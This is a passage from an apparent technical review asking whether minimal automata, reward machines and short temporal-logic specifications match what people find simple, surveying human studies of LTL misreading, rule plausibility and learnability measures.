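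In a separate study, 100 people rated how human-like games seemed on a scale from 1 to 5. Games that people had invented scored 2.8 on average. Computer-generated games with the same general make-up as a human game scored 2.7, a difference that was not statistically significant. Generated games with a make-up that no human game had scored 2.1. People may have rated this last group lower partly because some of the games were long, but Davidson and colleagues also noticed that the parts of these games sometimes did not form a coherent whole. States, bits and formula length do not measure whether the parts of a task belong together.

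Translating the games into programs adds further uncertainty. To test the translations, Davidson and colleagues ran the programs on recordings of the inventors playing. In 86 of the 98 cases, the inventor satisfied at least one component of the program for their own game, and in 56 of those they satisfied every component. The other cases are not necessarily translation errors, because some people may have failed at their own game or not tried very hard. But the programs are still the researchers' interpretation of what people wrote, and another team might have divided the games into different parts.

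### Tasks in reward-machine benchmarks

Reward machine researchers usually test their methods on tasks they have set themselves. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi, 2025) extends the toy office with larger maps and five main tasks. Two of the tasks are alike, since the agent delivers coffee in one and mail in the other. The sizes below leave out the penalty for hitting a decoration and assume eight events: the four lettered places, the coffee machine, the mail room, the office and "nothing".

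| Task | States | Bits | Symbols in LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver coffee (or mail) to the office | 3 | 41 | 5 |
| Collect coffee and mail in any order, then go to the office | 5 | 98 | 11 |
| Visit A, B, C and D in order | 5 | 98 | 11 |
| Visit A, B, C and D in order, then collect coffee and mail in any order, then go to the office | 9 | 237 | 23 |

All three measures rank these tasks in the same order, including a tie between collecting two items and visiting four places. Results on this benchmark therefore can't show which measure is closer to people's idea of simplicity.

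The agreement depends on the choice of tasks. The benchmark includes an unordered set of only two items, and requiring coffee before mail would save just one state. If the agent had to collect five items in any order before going to the office, the automaton would need 33 states, compared with 7 for a fixed order. None of the tasks is a parity rule or involves counting beyond what a list of places requires.

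These tasks are weak evidence about what people in general find natural, because the researchers who chose them already think in terms of automata. Trapasso and colleagues present each task as a diagram of a reward machine, and a machine with dozens of states would be hard to draw. A task that is easy to describe in words but needs 32 states is therefore less likely to become a benchmark. Even so, the researchers chose fetching coffee as their simplest task when they could have chosen a two-state parity rule.

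## Are smaller formal specifications easier for people to read?

A formal specification states what a system should do in a language such as LTL. People usually work through a smaller one faster, especially when the two mean the same thing. But people often misread very short formulas, and they sometimes find a longer rule more convincing than a shorter one. The experiments used formulas, lists of rules and decision trees, so they are only indirect evidence about the common claim that a minimal automaton is easier to interpret.

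### A claim that few researchers have tested

Corazza and colleagues claim that smaller reward machines are easier for people to read. Their example is an agent that has to find equipment, dig up gold or platinum and take it to market. Its reward machine has five states: start, equipped, carrying gold, carrying platinum and finished. It looks easy enough to read, but the paper's case studies compare learning algorithms and don't test how well people read the machines.

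Minimising can also remove a distinction that a reader would want. Prices in this example vary at random, and Corazza and colleagues show that two machines lead to the same best behaviour if their average rewards match. If gold and platinum fetched the same price on average, the two "carrying" states could merge. The resulting four-state machine would lead to the same best behaviour, but it would no longer show which ore the agent was carrying.

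Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, looked for evidence behind such claims in papers on temporal logic and interpretability published between 2012 and 2022. They found 25 that presented formal specifications as interpretable by people. Three cited social science research in support, but none of the 25 had tested the specifications on anyone except the authors.

Siu and colleagues also give examples of the formulas in this literature. One has the short form "(A and B) or (not A and C)", but A stands for "z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491", and B and C are similar. A reader can follow the logic without understanding what the system does.

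### Short formulas that people misread

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how people understand LTL in four rounds. In the first, 90 students wrote questions for one another, which exposed mistakes an expert might not have anticipated. The team turned the most revealing questions into surveys for 57 more students, 29 researchers with some LTL experience, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud.

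A follow-up by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, adds five surveys with more than 3,000 responses. Three of them cover the finite-trace version of LTL. The table shows the share of wrong answers in both projects, with the follow-up surveys in the last five rows. The questions varied, so small differences between groups mean little.

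| Group | Describing a formula in English | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students of applied logic | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |
| 22 students of self-programming agents, 2023 | 16% | 21% |
| 18 students of self-programming agents, 2024 | 16% | 25% |
| 24 people reached through a research symposium | 20% | 34% |
| 31 students of embedded systems, before any lecture on LTL | 48% | 66% |
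| 24 students of embedded systems, after the lecture | 39% | 63% |

Most of the formulas that people had to describe in the first project have five to ten symbols, and the one for the coffee errand has five. So people who know the language have trouble even with formulas this short. Three examples show what goes wrong. In them, "red" and "blue" are lights that can be on or off.

| Formula | Symbols | Correct meaning | Common misunderstanding |
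|---|---|---|---|
| red implies next next next red | 6 | If red is on now, it is on three steps from now | Whenever red is on, it is on three steps later |
| red until blue | 3 | Blue comes on at some point, and red is on until then | Red stays on while blue is off, and blue may never come on |
| eventually (red and next always not red) | 7 | Red comes on at least once, and at some point goes off for good | Red comes on exactly once |

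Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 who thought aloud misunderstood "until" in this way. Others thought that red had to go off when blue came on, a reading that Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) contrast with the correct one in *Eventually, Understanding*. The third formula was an attempt to write "exactly once". It would be correct if "eventually" picked out the first time red comes on. But "eventually" can pick out any time red comes on, so the formula allows red to flash repeatedly before it goes off for good. Four answers from the researchers contained this error, and 15 students also made it.

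In all three cases, people assumed something that the formula doesn't state. This works in conversation, where "if the light is on, it will be on three steps later" sounds like a general rule. But without "always", an LTL formula applies only to the first moment of the trace.

The correct formulas for what people had in mind are longer. Adding "always" to the first brings it to seven symbols, and "exactly once" takes nine. A writer could also spell out "red until blue" as "red until blue, and eventually blue", which means the same but has twice as many symbols. A learner that minimises length would drop "and eventually blue". Greenman and colleagues point out that the extra words may mean the writer has misunderstood "until". They might still help a reader with the same misunderstanding, but the surveys did not test this.

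Shortcuts in notation can cause similar problems. The second round used Electrum, a modelling language in which "after" means "in the next state" and a space between two statements means "and". One student, asked for a light that goes off whenever it is on and then comes on again, wrote "always (red after (not red) and (not red) after red)". In Electrum, this requires red to be both on and off at every step, which is impossible. Because of such mistakes, the board of Alloy, the tool that Electrum extends, agreed to stop counting a space within a line as "and".

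Finite traces give readers another way to misread a short formula. "Always next red" has only three symbols. On an endless trace, it means that red is on from the second step onwards, but no finite trace can satisfy it because the last step has no next step.

### Checking what a specification allows

A person who understands a formula may still fail to see its consequences. Siu and colleagues tested this with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. The researchers used signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL that can include time limits and numerical thresholds.

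Each person judged 30 specifications for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. A specification was valid if at least one plan satisfied it and every such plan would win. People saw the specifications in three formats: formulas, indented English text and decision trees.

Participants judged validity correctly 45 per cent of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants preferred the English text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols probably weren't the main obstacle.

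The specifications had between 17 and 49 symbols, and neither their length nor their nesting depth significantly predicted whether people judged them correctly. People tended to make slightly more mistakes on the more complex ones, and Siu and colleagues think stronger influences may have hidden a real effect. Even so, if the shorter specifications had been much easier to check, the difference would probably have shown up across a range this wide.

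People typically erred by accepting a specification that allowed the team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that these participants may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. Stopping there is a particular problem with small automata. In the lift-door example, the smallest version of the rule was also the most permissive, and a reader who looks only for acceptable behaviour will not notice what else it permits.

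Participants were also almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Those familiar with formal methods did somewhat better on average, but they were very confident even when they were wrong.

This was a harder test than reading a formula, because people had to think about every possible plan. When the 57 students in Greenman and colleagues' second round judged one trace at a time, only 64 of their 513 answers showed a misunderstanding. Much of the difficulty in the capture-the-flag experiment may therefore have come from working out a specification's consequences. But people also have to work these out when they read a specification to find out whether a robot is safe.

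Training does not seem to be an easy remedy. *STL: Still Tricky Logic (for System Validation, Even When Showing Your Work)* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to use active learning, a standard teaching method in which people work through problems themselves.

### Longer rules can be more convincing

*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) distinguishes three qualities that people often call interpretability. A rule is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases. It is more justifiable if it conflicts less with what they already know, and more plausible if they are more likely to accept it.

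A short rule can lack any of these. Fürnkranz and colleagues borrow a joke about directions that tell a driver to take every left turn except onto prime-numbered highways and streets named after presidents. The directions are compact but very hard to follow. Another of their examples is a parity rule: the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones. Anybody can apply this rule, and nobody would believe it. (Comprehensible in this sense does not mean that people can put the rule into words, which they often fail to do even when they predict correctly.)

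The researchers tested whether people believe shorter rules more readily, using pairs of rules that a program had learned from data. Each pair had a short rule and a long one that applied to about the same number of cases. For example, one short rule was that a mushroom is poisonous if it smells foul, and it correctly identified 2,160 poisonous mushrooms. A long rule with five conditions, including a white veil, closely spaced gills and a single ring, correctly identified 2,192. Neither rule misclassified any edible mushrooms.

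People recruited online said which rule in each pair was more plausible, and how strongly they preferred it. In the table, a positive correlation means they favoured longer rules.

| Subject | Pairs | Judgements | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 |
| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 |
| Poisonous mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 |

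Only the correlations for cities and mushrooms were statistically significant. There was no sign of a preference for short rules in any of the four subjects.

Part of the preference for long rules may come from a misunderstanding of "and". "Friends and colleagues" usually means everybody in either group, so some people may think that an extra condition makes a rule cover more cases. In a second experiment, participants first had to pass a test of whether they understood the logical sense of "and". The correlation for cities fell to −0.03, but for mushrooms it was still 0.28. The test also excluded many more people, raising the failure rate for mushrooms from 13 to 44 per cent. Those who remained may have differed in other ways, so understanding "and" may not explain the whole fall.

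Another explanation is that a short rule can distinguish things without describing them well. "An animal with a trunk is an elephant" is enough to tell elephants from other animals, but it is a poor description of an elephant. A learner that minimises size keeps only what is necessary to separate the examples. People who want to know what a task involves may prefer a fuller description, even if some of it is redundant.

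Earlier studies that Fürnkranz and colleagues review suggest that background knowledge matters too. Medical experts rejected some learned rules as too short. In another study, 100 students found larger models of employment conditions, which they knew something about, easier to understand, but preferred smaller models for prescribing contact lenses.

### What a smaller specification saves

The case for minimality is stronger when judging how much work a specification takes to use. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, gave people lists of rules about which foods or medicines would suit imaginary aliens. One rule was that an alien should get dairy or vegetables if it was calm, or if it was grumpy and the weather was rainy. People used the lists to choose a recommendation, check one, or decide whether it would still be right if the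 circumstances changed. The analysis covers 367 people who had passed practice questions.

The table shows how each change to the list affected the time that people took to reach a correct answer.

| Change | Extra seconds, foods | Extra seconds, medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more item in each recommendation | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Naming the new concepts instead of spelling them out | 7.9 | 13.0 |
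| Repeating the conditions once more | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Longer lists took more time, but after correction for multiple tests the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two subject areas. This was foods according to the paper's text, but the figures point to medicines. Repetition had no clear effect. None of the changes clearly affected accuracy, perhaps because people were told to put accuracy before speed.

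New concepts, meaning combinations of conditions that recur in the list, took people the most time. People were faster when the list spelled out the combination each time, although the researchers had expected that defining it once under a name would help. Lage and colleagues suggest that the named version may have been harder to scan. Shortening a description by storing patterns in a library therefore may not make it easier to read. A name saves effort for someone who already knows the pattern, but a new reader has to learn the name and keep looking it up.

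The best evidence for minimality comes from comparing specifications that differ in size but not in meaning. In *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping* (2026), Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues asked 186 people to play the role of soldiers at a checkpoint and classify approaching vehicles as hostile or civilian. The right answer depended on whether the vehicle had several occupants, whether it slowed down, and whether there were other signs of a threat.

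One group learned a small decision tree with three questions. If a vehicle had several occupants, it was civilian and no more questions were needed. A second group learned a complete tree, which needed seven questions because every path covered all three features. A third learned a table of all eight combinations. Both trees and the table gave the same answer for every vehicle.

| | Small tree | Complete tree | Table |
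|---|---|---|---|
| Trials needed to learn it (median, minimum possible 40) | 47 | 52.5 | 50.5 |
| Time spent reading feedback (median) | 136 seconds | 198 seconds | 227 seconds |
| Mistakes in applying it (mean) | 10% | 13% | 13% |
| People who later reproduced it perfectly from memory | 94% | 79% | 48% |

The small tree did best on every measure. The abstract describes all the effects as large, but those on the number of trials and on mistakes were only small to medium. The result agrees with Oprea's finding that people dislike carrying out a rule with redundant states. The complete tree is similarly redundant because it contains questions whose answers make no difference.

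Keller and colleagues' experiment supports shrinking an automaton once somebody has decided what the task is, but not choosing the smallest automaton that fits a set of examples, because that automaton may define a different task. For the designer who wanted exactly one coffee, it defined the task as an odd number of coffees.

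## Can a learner's simplicity measure be brought closer to people's?

A small change to the code can make an automaton learner prefer "exactly one coffee" to "an odd number of coffees". Choosing code lengths that match human judgements in general is harder, because nobody seems to have collected enough judgements about sequences of events. Ordinary language can help with part of this problem, since people already have words for the tasks they find natural. Another proposal is to replace description length with a measure of how quickly a neural network learns each rule.

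### Adding a counter to the code

The six traces that the designer of the coffee robot labelled fit a two-state automaton for "an odd number", which takes 6 bits. The intended rule, "exactly one", takes 12.5. Suppose the designer extends the code so that a rule can be either a table of transitions, as before, or a statement about a count. One bit distinguishes the two kinds. A count statement then needs:

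- an event, which takes 1 bit when there are two events
- a comparison ("exactly", "at least" or "fewer than"), which takes log2(3), or 1.6 bits
- a whole number, which in a standard code takes 1 bit for one, 3 bits for two or three, and 13 bits for 100

"Exactly one coffee" now takes 1 + 1 + 1.6 + 1 = 4.6 bits. The parity rule still needs its table, so it takes 7 bits. No other count statement fits the six traces, so the learner returns the intended rule without more examples. The counter also shortens the descriptions of rules with large numbers. With six events, "visit A at least 100 times" falls from about 4,100 bits to 18.

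This works only because the list of comparisons leaves out "an odd number of". If the designer adds it as a fourth comparison with the same probability as the others, the parity rule wins again:

| Code | "Exactly one" | "An odd number" |
|---|---|---|
| Table of transitions | 12.5 bits | 6 bits |
| Table, with a probability of 3/4 for staying in the same state | 10.7 | 6.8 |
| Table or count | 4.6 | 7 |
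| Table or count, with "odd" as a fourth comparison | 5 | 4 |

The designer can keep "odd" in the code, because giving it any probability below 1/7 makes "exactly one" the simpler rule. The collections of human tasks suggest that the right value is low, since the language that Davidson and colleagues built for 98 invented games has no operator for remainders. But a full code has many such probabilities, and fitting them takes human data. Piantadosi and colleagues needed answers from 1,596 people to fit their grammars for sets of shapes. The closest equivalent for automata is Kendall and Oprea's experiment, which used eight processes, too few to fit more than one or two weights.

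A primitive for unordered sets would save more bits than a counter. If the code has four kinds of statement, 2 bits select this one and 6 more mark which of the six events are in the set. Visiting five places in any order then takes 8 bits instead of 992. Under the guarantee for MDL learners, about 85 traces are enough to learn this rule, compared with about 7,000 without the primitive. Named sub-tasks also save bits if the learner uses them often enough to offset the bits needed to define them.

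A designer could also keep the table and add a penalty for each pattern that a person must distinguish in the data. The number of these patterns, called partition complexity, predicted what people inferred better than state count did. The parity rule has four such patterns, while "exactly one" has one because the measure ignores any finite stretch before the answer settles. A penalty of just over 2 bits per pattern is enough to rank "exactly one" as simpler than parity. But "exactly seven" also has one pattern, so both "exactly" rules get the same penalty.

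Any list of primitives chosen in advance will also leave out some rules that people find easy. The "wudsy" experiment's creator had picked 28 primitives to suit its concepts. In *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, Ellis (2023) asked 16 new people to learn two concepts that those primitives can't express, "shapes with the majority colour" and "shapes with the least common colour". The participants needed only two or three sets of examples.

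### Ordinary language as the prior

Ellis's model expresses rules in English instead of building them from a fixed list of primitives. A language model is given the examples and generates up to 100 rules in words, such as "powers of two" for the numbers 16, 8, 2 and 64. Another language model translates each rule into a short computer program, which determines what the rule covers. Ellis's model then predicts by a vote among the rules, weighting each by its prior and by how well it fits the examples.

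Ellis fitted the prior to human judgements. A standard program converts each sentence into a list of 384 numbers, φ, that summarises its meaning. The prior is

P(sentence) ∝ e^(θ·φ)

where θ is a list of 384 weights, chosen to make the model's predictions match people's answers. Taking logarithms turns this into a description length, in which each of the 384 numbers adds or removes bits in proportion to its weight. The result is a measure of simplicity that comes from human data and doesn't depend on the number of words. This matters for the coffee robot, since "exactly one coffee" is only two words shorter than "an odd number of coffees".

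In one test, eight people saw a few numbers from a hidden category and rated how likely other numbers were to belong to it. The model with fitted weights matched their average ratings closely. When Ellis had the language model propose rules as Python programs instead of English sentences, the match was significantly worse, even with refitted weights.

On the wudsy data, the model explained 81 per cent of the variance in people's answers for concepts that Ellis had left out of the fitting. A conventional grammar did somewhat worse, even with a search through about a billion candidates. The fitting was essential because without it the prior depended heavily on how the language model happened to word a rule. The fitted model also predicted how many sets of examples people would need to learn the two new colour concepts, giving two for the majority colour and four for the least common, for which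 people needed three.

Ellis doubts whether the model can handle complex systems of rules, and an automaton with many states is one. The model gives older examples less weight, but Ellis notes that it still doesn't account well for the effects of memory and the order of examples. English is also ambiguous, and translating a sentence into Python fixes one meaning without showing the alternatives. The lift-door rule, for example, is one sentence with 64 possible versions.

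Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022), in *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, used language to train an agent rather than to score rules. Their agent uncovered tiles on a four-by-four board and tried to find all the red ones while revealing as few white ones as possible. To get boards that people find natural, the researchers showed someone a board with one tile covered and asked what colour it should be if a very simple rule had produced the board. The next person saw the result with a different tile covered, and so on. The 500 most frequent boards became the human set. A neural network generated a control set with similar statistics.

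People did better on the human boards than on the control boards. An ordinary agent did better on the control boards, even though it had trained only on human boards. Kumar and colleagues then trained agents to also predict a numerical summary of a description of the hidden board.

| Description the agent had to predict | Where the agent did better |
|---|---|
| None | control boards |
| Sentences that people wrote | human boards |
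| Automatic sentences listing each red tile's row and column | control boards |
| Programs that reuse stored sub-routines | human boards |
| Programs without stored sub-routines | no significant difference |

The agent that learned from people's sentences also did worse on the control boards than the ordinary agent, so the sentences had not made it better at everything. People often used words for whole shapes, such as "U shape", where the automatic sentences listed tiles. Boards with short human descriptions tended to have short programs, but only if the program-writing system could store sub-routines. This is some of the best evidence that named sub-tasks bring a machine's description lengths closer to people's.

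Kumar and colleagues' work is still far from providing a measure that an automaton learner could use. The preference for human boards is encoded in the agent's network, so they can observe it only through the agent's performance. They also needed 9 to 12 descriptions of each board, which would be very expensive for larger tasks, and the boards have no sequence of events.

### Reward machines written from text

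If the designer can describe the task, a program may not need to infer it from traces. In *ARM-FM*, Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) had the language model GPT-4o write reward machines from a text description and a picture of the environment. They used a second prompt to have a language model critique the machines and suggest corrections over several rounds. Both prompts include an instruction to keep the number of states and transitions to a minimum.

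Asking for a small machine is safer here than when learning from examples, because the text already specifies the task. The generated machines are also not strictly minimal. In one task, the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a green square. Two states are enough to check whether the agent has reached the square. The generated machine has four, corresponding to the steps a person would name, because the prompts also call for rewards along the way.

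The agents trained with these machines solved three difficult grid tasks on which every rival method failed, and learned to mine a diamond in a game resembling Minecraft. But for some tasks, a person had to correct the machine. One machine had no transition for dropping the key after picking it up. Another gave too few rewards along the way, and the person suggested rewarding progress such as entering a new room. Both corrections added detail, which the request for compactness discourages.

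In *RM-VLM*, Parac and Ardon (2026) compared machines generated by a language model with machines written by experts. One of their 12 tasks is to visit both red objects, then both blue ones, then both green ones. That instruction fits in one sentence, but its automaton needs ten states even without a state for failure. The language model breaks each task into sub-tasks, writes a small machine for each and combines them. In 114 of 120 runs, the result was equivalent to the expert's machine on every trace. The other six machines were malformed.

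The agents in that study also beat all the rival methods that did not use reward machines, succeeding 53 to 100 per cent of the time in the main experiment. But Parac and Ardon trained them with the expert-written machines, so these results are evidence for the value of reward machines in general, not of the generated ones. They also state that reward machines can't capture counting, which is true only of counts with no upper limit.

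Neither study compared its machines with human judgements of simplicity by asking people which of two machines seemed simpler, or which rule they would infer from the same traces. Castanver and colleagues used another language model to judge whether the machines for 1,000 tasks were correct. In the other study, the expert machines provide a human standard for what an instruction means. The 95 per cent agreement may also be higher than it would be for everyday instructions, which are often less carefully worded.

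Text helps most when the designer already knows how to state the task. The coffee robot's designer could write "deliver exactly one coffee" and use the six traces as a check. Text helps less when a program must infer someone's task by watching them, which is when a measure of simplicity matters most.

### Measuring how quickly a network learns

Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik propose measuring how easily a neural network learns a rule, without fixing a description language first. They call such networks "cognitive thermometers". In an early experiment, they trained networks to judge whether a made-up quantifier was true of a scene. The networks learned "at least 4" and "at most 3" faster than the non-monotone "at least 6 or at most 2".

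Haberland and Steinert-Threlkeld extended this in 2025 to a wide range of quantifiers generated from a grammar, and found that networks learned more monotone quantifiers more easily. The order was largely the same for LSTMs and Transformers, two quite different network designs. In a follow-up analysis, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik report that ease of learning predicted monotonicity much better than formula length did, and that formula length added very little once they had accounted for ease of learning. This is evidence about a property of the words that languages have, not a direct comparison with how people learn.

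Carcassi and Szymanik trained 25 small networks on each of the 65,536 Boolean categories that four features allow. They compared the networks' average error during training with formula length in 358 vocabularies. Categories with longer formulas tended to be harder to learn in every vocabulary, but the rank correlation ranged from 0.22 to 0.77. It was much lower in vocabularies that include XOR or "if and only if", which make parity rules short. Parity rules were hard for the networks to learn, as they are for people, but a count of states does not predict this difficulty.

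A recent experiment helps to explain why. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, 2026) trained small Transformers on rows of 20 cells, each 0 or 1. A fixed rule updates every cell from its own value and those of its two neighbours, and the network had to predict the next eight rows. Any such rule can be written as a list of eight outputs, one for each combination of the three values, so every rule takes 8 bits. Rule 150 is a parity rule, which makes a cell 1 if an odd number of the three cells are 1. Rule 90 applies the same test to the two neighbours only, and Rule 110 is not a parity rule.

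So and colleagues calculated how much of the uncertainty about a cell's next value, out of 1 bit, a learner can remove by looking at only some of the three cells:

| Rule | No cells | One cell | Two cells | Three cells | How the networks did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.75 | 1 | learned it quickly |
| 90 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | learned it, but more slowly with large training sets |
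| 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | rarely learned it |

Rule 110 gives a learner something to start from, since even a single cell helps a little. Rule 150 gives no help until the learner combines all three cells. The same calculation works for the two-state processes that people had to infer in Kendall and Oprea's experiment, assuming that both inputs are equally common:

| Process | Uncertainty removed by the best single letter | People who inferred it |
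|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1 bit | 76% |
| Instruct | 1 bit | 64% |
| Hybrid | 0.54 | 35% |
| Switch | 0 | 22% |

Four processes are too few to establish a law, but the measure puts them in the right order, even though all four have the same number of states and bits. It also rates "exactly one" as simpler than "an odd number". Among the 32 possible traces of five events, a learner that always answers "failure" is right 27 times for "exactly one" and only 16 times for "an odd number". Knowing four of the five events doesn't improve its accuracy for "an odd number".

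But ease of learning depends on the examples as well as the rule. With large training sets, So and colleagues' networks learned Rule 90 much faster when the training rows had unusually many 1s, which made single cells informative. All the networks were tested on the same ordinary rows. A designer who uses ease of learning as a measure therefore has to choose a set of examples, much as one who uses length has to choose a vocabulary.

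It is also an awkward way to choose between automata. "Exactly one" and "an odd number" agree on all six of the coffee robot's traces, so training a network on those traces can't show which rule is easier. The learner would have to generate new traces for each candidate, train networks on them and compare the results. For the Boolean categories, Carcassi and Szymanik had to train more than 1.6 million networks.

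### Language models as learners

A language model can learn a concept from examples in its prompt, which avoids training a new network for every rule. In *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024) gave four models 20 examples of who did or did not have "bnik of the apples". The made-up word "bnik" stood for a numerical concept, such as "between 5 and 10", which has three operators (two comparisons and an "and").

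Accuracy fell as the number of operators rose from one to five. The drop was clearest for Google's Gemma 2-9B, which fell from 83 to 66 per cent. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, the largest of the four models, fell from 90 to 74 per cent. The correlations between complexity and accuracy were strong (−0.85 to −0.96), but each was calculated from only five averages, and the one for Qwen2-72B narrowly missed statistical significance. Wang and colleagues leave a detailed comparison with human learning to future work, and note that newer models may behave differently.

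*In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) comes closer to the problem an automaton learner faces, because several rules fit the examples. The paper gave GPT-4 examples that fitted both a rule about a single feature and a rule about the majority of three features, and GPT-4 used the single-feature rule. When the examples fitted only the majority rule, GPT-4 used that one, so it could learn either.

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may have picked up human preferences. That would help a designer who wants a humanlike measure, but this possibility also makes the models weak evidence that ease of learning is the same for every learner.

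### Do all learners find the same rules easy?

Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik turn that idea into a thesis, proposing that meanings have the same order of difficulty for all sufficiently general learners, apart from small differences like the constant in the invariance theorem for Kolmogorov complexity. The properties that words share across languages would then follow this order.

One objection comes from the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learner does better than any other on average over all possible rules. A learner that does well on some rules must do badly on others, and another learner can have the opposite strengths, so learners share no common order of difficulty over all possible rules.

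Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik accept this and say that their thesis is false if left unqualified. They restrict it to "sufficiently natural" sets of meanings, and bet that general learners resembling human ones will agree on the meanings that languages use. They say the central problem of their programme is to work out where this holds.

The agreement between LSTMs and Transformers supports the thesis, but both are neural networks trained in much the same way. A program that searches for the smallest automaton is also fairly general, since it can learn any rule that a finite automaton can express, yet parity rules, which people find hard, are among the first it finds. This example doesn't contradict the thesis if such a program is not general enough, or if parity rules are not natural enough. Either exclusion may be reasonable, but if the only reason for it is that people find parity hard,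 the order of difficulty comes from people, and measuring it still requires human data.
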